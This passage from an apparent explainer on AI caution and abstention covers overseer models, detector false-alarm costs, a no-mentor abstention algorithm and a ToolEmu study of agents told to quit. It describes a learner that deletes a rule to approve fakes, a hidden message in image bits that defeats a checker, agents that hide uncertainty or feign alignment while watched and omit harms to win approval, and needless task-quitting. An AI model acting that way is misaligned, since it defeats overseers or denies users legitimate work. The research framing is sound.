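3. The learner deletes the rule that requires a real sandwich.
4. From then on, it approves every such fake without asking.

This run is a success by the KWIK standard, since the learner abstained once and then predicted her verdicts perfectly. More sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding them would work against a highly capable system. They would prefer a system that learns goals about the world itself, so that it wouldn't value fooling every sensor at once. Abstaining can't achieve this because it doesn't change what the model predicts.

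A cleverer overseer isn't always enough either. In another example, one system draws pictures of cats and a second checks them for hidden messages. The least significant bits of a picture with no hidden message are random, and an encrypted message looks random too, so without the key the checker can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

### The cost of asking

Suppose the overseer model handles a million actions a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are outside its competence. A detector catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. It therefore catches 950, misses 50, and raises 49,950 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the resulting 50,900 queries concern actions outside the model's competence.

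At one minute per query, this takes 848 hours a day, the work of about 106 people working eight hours each. Each person would answer about 480 queries a day, of which nine would be real. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts.

This is a very good detector. If the scores of both kinds of action are normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROC is 0.99. A stricter threshold saves time but lets more cases through:

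| False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Queries about real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 830 | 170 | 9,990 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 580 | 420 | 999 | 37% |

These figures count a case as caught once a person sees it. Suppose the reviewers can judge 60% of the 950 caught cases, know that they can't judge 30%, and are confidently wrong about 10%. They then settle 570 cases, give no usable answer on 285, and give a wrong answer on 95. A perfect detector would also catch the remaining 50, but at the same rates the reviewers would be wrong about 100. In this example, better human judgement would prevent more errors than a better detector.

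### What to do with a flag

Asking the manager is only one possible response to a flag:

| Response | She can judge | She knows she can't | She is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | Settles the case | Wastes her time | Adds a wrong label |
| Ask her with AI assistance | May save time | May let her judge | May reveal the error |
| Refuse | Loses the action if it was good | The same | Prevents the harm |
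| Take a safe default | Delays the action | Gains time to find an expert | Prevents the harm unless she then approves |

Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that an AI system should help people judge its actions by producing a report along with each one. For a novel, the report could list the books it borrows from. Training would reward an informative report even when it lowered the novel's rating. But nobody knows what form such reports should take in general. A list of books wouldn't reveal a hidden message, or a kind of cheating that nobody had thought of. Assistance can also do harm. If an AI system wrongly describes the firmware as a minor update, the manager goes from knowing she can't judge it to being confidently wrong.

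Abstaining is safe if doing nothing causes no harm. A robot already holding a full kettle needs a safe default instead, such as putting the kettle back on its base. Plaut wants agents to do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives. The fallback can also fail in an unfamiliar situation, for instance if somebody has left a laptop where the kettle's base usually stands.

### Abstaining without a mentor

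Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask. In each round it either commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent sees the reward only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining. They make three further assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.
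- The distance of an input from a fixed point, the origin, measures how unfamiliar it is, and committing at the origin earns a positive reward.
- The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Committing at distance r can therefore lose at most L·r, but this doesn't limit the loss overall because r can be arbitrarily large. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret, where regret is the loss compared with the better choice in each round.

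Caution isn't always enough, though. Suppose L is 1 and 1,000 inputs are all at distance 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that never commits gives up 1,000 points in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. The agent can't find out which case it is in without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero when inputs are this unfamiliar.

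Their algorithm works between these extremes. It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the rewards there show that committing is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

This is less safe than the word "caution" suggests. If the vase is inside the trusted region, the robot will keep breaking vases until it has enough evidence to stop. Liaw and Plaut treat such mistakes as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that in their model a long enough run can make up for any error.

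They also describe a drawback of caution. If the share of inputs beyond distance r falls only as 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of a million inputs, even if committing would have been fine. With n numbers describing each input, the rest of the regret bound grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1). For n = 1 and a million rounds, this is 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained could lose at most a million, so the bound is informative only for longer runs.

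The agent also has to observe a noisy version of the true reward after it commits. This setup suits actions that nobody can judge in advance but whose results are obvious, such as a new way of grinding coffee. It wouldn't help with the fake sandwich if the reward came from the person who was fooled.

### Telling agents to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of abstaining in language-model agents. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and health records. The instructions are harmless but incomplete, and the simulator sets up situations where a wrong guess does damage. In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the wallet address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A careful agent stops and asks instead of picking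 the first.

The researchers ran twelve models with the standard prompt and with two additions to it. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The average changes were:

| Addition to the prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit if it can't rule out harm or lacks information it needs | +0.40 | −0.03 |

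Permitting agents to quit therefore had less than half the effect of explicitly requiring them to. The stricter prompt also included an instruction not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or if the agent could safely find out more first.

The averages combine very different results. With the stricter prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks. Its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and its helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4o quit 58% and lost 0.31 in helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly. Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, while the six open models became slightly more helpful.

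Claude could abandon most of its tasks and lose little helpfulness partly because it had scored only 1.05 out of 3 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues also think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The tasks were chosen for their risks, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. If only one task in a thousand were risky, needless quitting could reduce helpfulness by far more than 0.03.

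Plaut, who supervised the project, points out that the gain may come from making agents think about safety rather than from quitting. The result for Qwen 3 8B supports this. Its safety score rose by 0.33 when it was merely allowed to quit, but it quit only four of the 144 tasks. Even if all four had risen from the lowest score to the highest, they would account for only 0.08 of the gain. Quitting probably mattered much more for Claude, partly because the scoring rules give full marks for safety to an agent that makes no risky tool call.

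The Bitcoin task is also easy to solve once the agent stops, because users can find out which wallet is theirs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about actions that users can't judge.

### Does caution scale?

Plaut argues that one person may be able to supervise many agents if the agents ask for supervision when they need it. Most work on "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise very capable systems, relies on the overseer to spot problems, whereas he wants the agent to raise them. He accepts that asking may become impractical if there are too many agents per person. For high-stakes uses, he says nobody should deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise. He expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway, so he also studies caution without a mentor.

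One objection is that abstaining gives up much of what makes advanced AI valuable. If the overseer model refuses every action that the manager can't judge, the robot can never do better than the best action she understands. Taylor and colleagues, citing Christiano, warn similarly that if safety techniques don't keep up as systems become more intelligent, there will be a large gap between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. A company that accepts the safer, slower option may then lose business to one that doesn't.

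How much we lose by abstaining depends on how many valuable actions are impossible for people to judge, rather than just hard to think of. The manager couldn't have invented a better way to grind coffee, but she can taste the result. The objection is strongest for actions whose effects appear late or can't be undone, because she can't try those first. But wrongly approving such an action would also do the most harm, so the lost gains are a weaker reason to go ahead without her.

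A second objection is that an uncooperative agent may hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably do this and avoid asking for help. He replies that he intends his approach as part of training, not as a monitor for catching such agents after deployment. The training would produce an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and so has a reason to ask. This reply depends on the training working. As Plaut notes, an agent might only pretend to be aligned while people are supervising it, so an agent that asks for help in training may still stop asking later.

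A separate overseer model avoids part of this problem because it calculates its own uncertainty instead of relying on the agent to report it. But it still depends on the agent's description of the action, and a robot optimizing for approval could omit the vase from that description.
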